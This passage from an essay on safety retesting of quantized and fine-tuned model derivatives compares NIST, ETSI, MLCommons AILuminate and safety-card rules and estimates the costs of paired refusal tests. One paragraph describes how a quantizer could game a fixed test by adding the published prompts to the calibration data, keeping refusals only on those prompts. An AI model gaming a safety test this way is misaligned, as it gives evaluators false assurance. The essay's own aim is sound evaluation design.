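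NIST's draft standard for AI documentation makes the model's lineage and cryptographic signature optional, and it has no rule on when to retest. However, it lets anyone write a "profile", a stricter version of the template for a particular purpose. Hugging Face could write one for derivatives that required the parent's name, the file's hash and a comparison of the derivative's refusals with the parent's. The standard would remain voluntary, but an uploader who claimed to follow the profile without running the comparison would be making a false claim. Comments closed on 16 September, and NIST plans to submit the final draft to a standards organisation, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial Zero Draft for AI Documentation* (2026).

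Management Solutions' *AI cybersecurity standard (ETSI EN 304 223)* explains that, under an existing European standard, organisations should treat major updates as significant changes and reassess their security measures. The standard concerns security against attackers, but a company that replaced a 16-bit model with a 4-bit one could reasonably count that as a major update.

The industry group MLCommons has the clearest rule on what counts as a different version. Its AILuminate benchmark grades chatbots on their answers to 12,000 hidden prompts per language. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* defines what the benchmark tests as a complete, fixed system, including settings such as temperature. Any change that affects how the system turns a prompt into a response makes it a different system, so a quantized build would need its own grade.

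The grades are too broad to compare builds. "Good" covers systems that give between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many violating responses as a reference model. If the reference model's rate is 2 per cent, an original at 1.1 per cent and its quantized copy at 2.9 per cent would both be "Good", although the copy's rate is more than twice the original's. The benchmark also doesn't penalise a model for refusing harmless requests.

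The smaller demo version is more useful for this purpose. It has 1,200 prompts and an open-source judge, according to MLCommons' *Technical Users*, and it shows the verdict on each prompt. Someone quantizing a model could run it on the original and the quantized version and compare the verdicts. If 20 per cent of them changed, the test could reliably detect a net shift of about 3.6 percentage points in the share of responses judged unsafe.

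| Question | Safety card | MAIAM | NIST draft | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which derivatives? | Fine-tuned, merged and distilled; quantized ones only by implication | All in principle, with strict limits only at higher tiers | Any model whose provider adopts the standard | Any chatbot submitted for testing |
| Who tests? | Whoever makes the derivative | Developer supplies evidence, independent body checks it | Left to the provider | System's owner, with MLCommons |
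| Who pays? | Not stated | Not stated | Provider pays for documentation | Not stated |
| What triggers a retest? | Listed changes and "significant" ones | No rule | No rule | Any change to the system, if the owner wants a grade |
| What follows a failure? | No rule | Narrower access or a higher tier | No rule | A lower grade |

### What a modest rule would cost

Suppose a developer had to compare 20 of its official quantized builds with the original, using the 625 harmful prompts needed to detect a 5-point shift with Kaya's paired design. The builds would produce 12,500 replies (20 × 625) and the original 625, for a total of 13,125.

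Kadadekar's audit took about 50 hours for 23,868 safety answers. At that rate, the 20-build test would take about 27 hours and cost $21 in processor rental. The table compares this with larger tests, assuming that a full expert evaluation takes three specialists two weeks (240 hours in total) at $100 an hour.

| Test of 20 builds | Work | Approximate cost |
|---|---:|---:|
| 625 harmful prompts | 13,125 replies | $21 |
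| The same, plus 625 harmless prompts | 26,250 replies | $42 |
| 12,000 prompts, as in AILuminate | 252,000 replies | $410 |
| Full expert evaluation | 4,800 expert hours | $480,000 |

The audit's models had fewer than 8 billion weights, and larger models cost more to run. But even at 50 times the price, the first test would cost about $1,050. If someone also reviewed 400 pairs of replies, as Kaya did, that would add about $330, at a minute a pair and $50 an hour.

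The gap widens if the rule covers every derivative. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) found about 2,700 labelled derivatives of just four small models on Hugging Face. Fully evaluating them all would take one expert 648,000 hours, or 324 years of work. Comparing each with its parent on 625 prompts would take about 3,500 processor hours and cost about $2,700. A hub could afford that, but someone would still have to find the right parent and chat template for each file.

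The cheap test detects only changes in what a model refuses to do, so experts would still have to look for other problems, such as new hacking skills in a distilled model.

### Objections to retesting

Volunteers can't take on compliance work. Most couldn't complete the full safety card, because it includes details that only the original developer knows, such as the number of people who attacked the model in testing. A quantizer could refer to the parent's card for those details and add the file's hash, quantization method and settings, with either a test result or the words "not tested". The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American non-profit, has asked NIST to explain how organisations should tailor the templates to their size and resources, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. Computing is a smaller obstacle than paperwork,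 since Kaya's tests ran on one Mac and Patodiya's screen for broken files takes 30 seconds. A rule limited to official builds would exempt volunteers but leave their files untested.

Labels may go out of date, or people may copy them without reading them. Chae and colleagues acknowledge research showing that compulsory disclosures, such as privacy notices, often fail to inform people. They reply that model cards are for technically skilled readers. Many developers fit that description, but a person who installs a model at home with one command may never see its card. The software could instead compare the file's hash with a published list and warn the user if nobody has tested that build. Even if the file doesn't change, a test result becomes less informative as new jailbreaks appear, so the label needs a date and the version of the test. MLCommons already ties each official score to a version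 of its benchmark.

Uploaders can easily switch hubs, so strict rules could drive them to less careful ones. The risk is greatest if a hub deletes every untested file. Toh and Jain concede that some developers will publish weights whatever the rules are. Chae and colleagues suggest rewards such as badges and better placement in search results, which give uploaders a reason to stay. A hub could combine these with a "not tested" label and remove only files that are broken or repeatedly linked to misuse.

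People can also optimise for a fixed test. Someone quantizing a model could add the published prompts to the calibration data, and the quantized model might then keep its refusals on those prompts but lose them on others. MLCommons keeps its official prompts secret for this reason. NIST's new programme for testing models also uses hidden data, though ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026) describes its first tasks as image analysis, not safety. Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to repeat a test, and a paired comparison needs results for individual prompts, which MLCommons doesn't release for its official set. A tester could still make the comparison by running the original and the derivative on the hidden prompts and publishing only how many verdicts changed in each direction.

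A sound test can still give false assurance if people apply it too widely. Kadadekar warns that others could use the index of refusal wording as a "safety-passed" stamp on models the audit didn't cover. The label "refusals within 5 points of the original on 625 English prompts" is harder to misuse than "safe".
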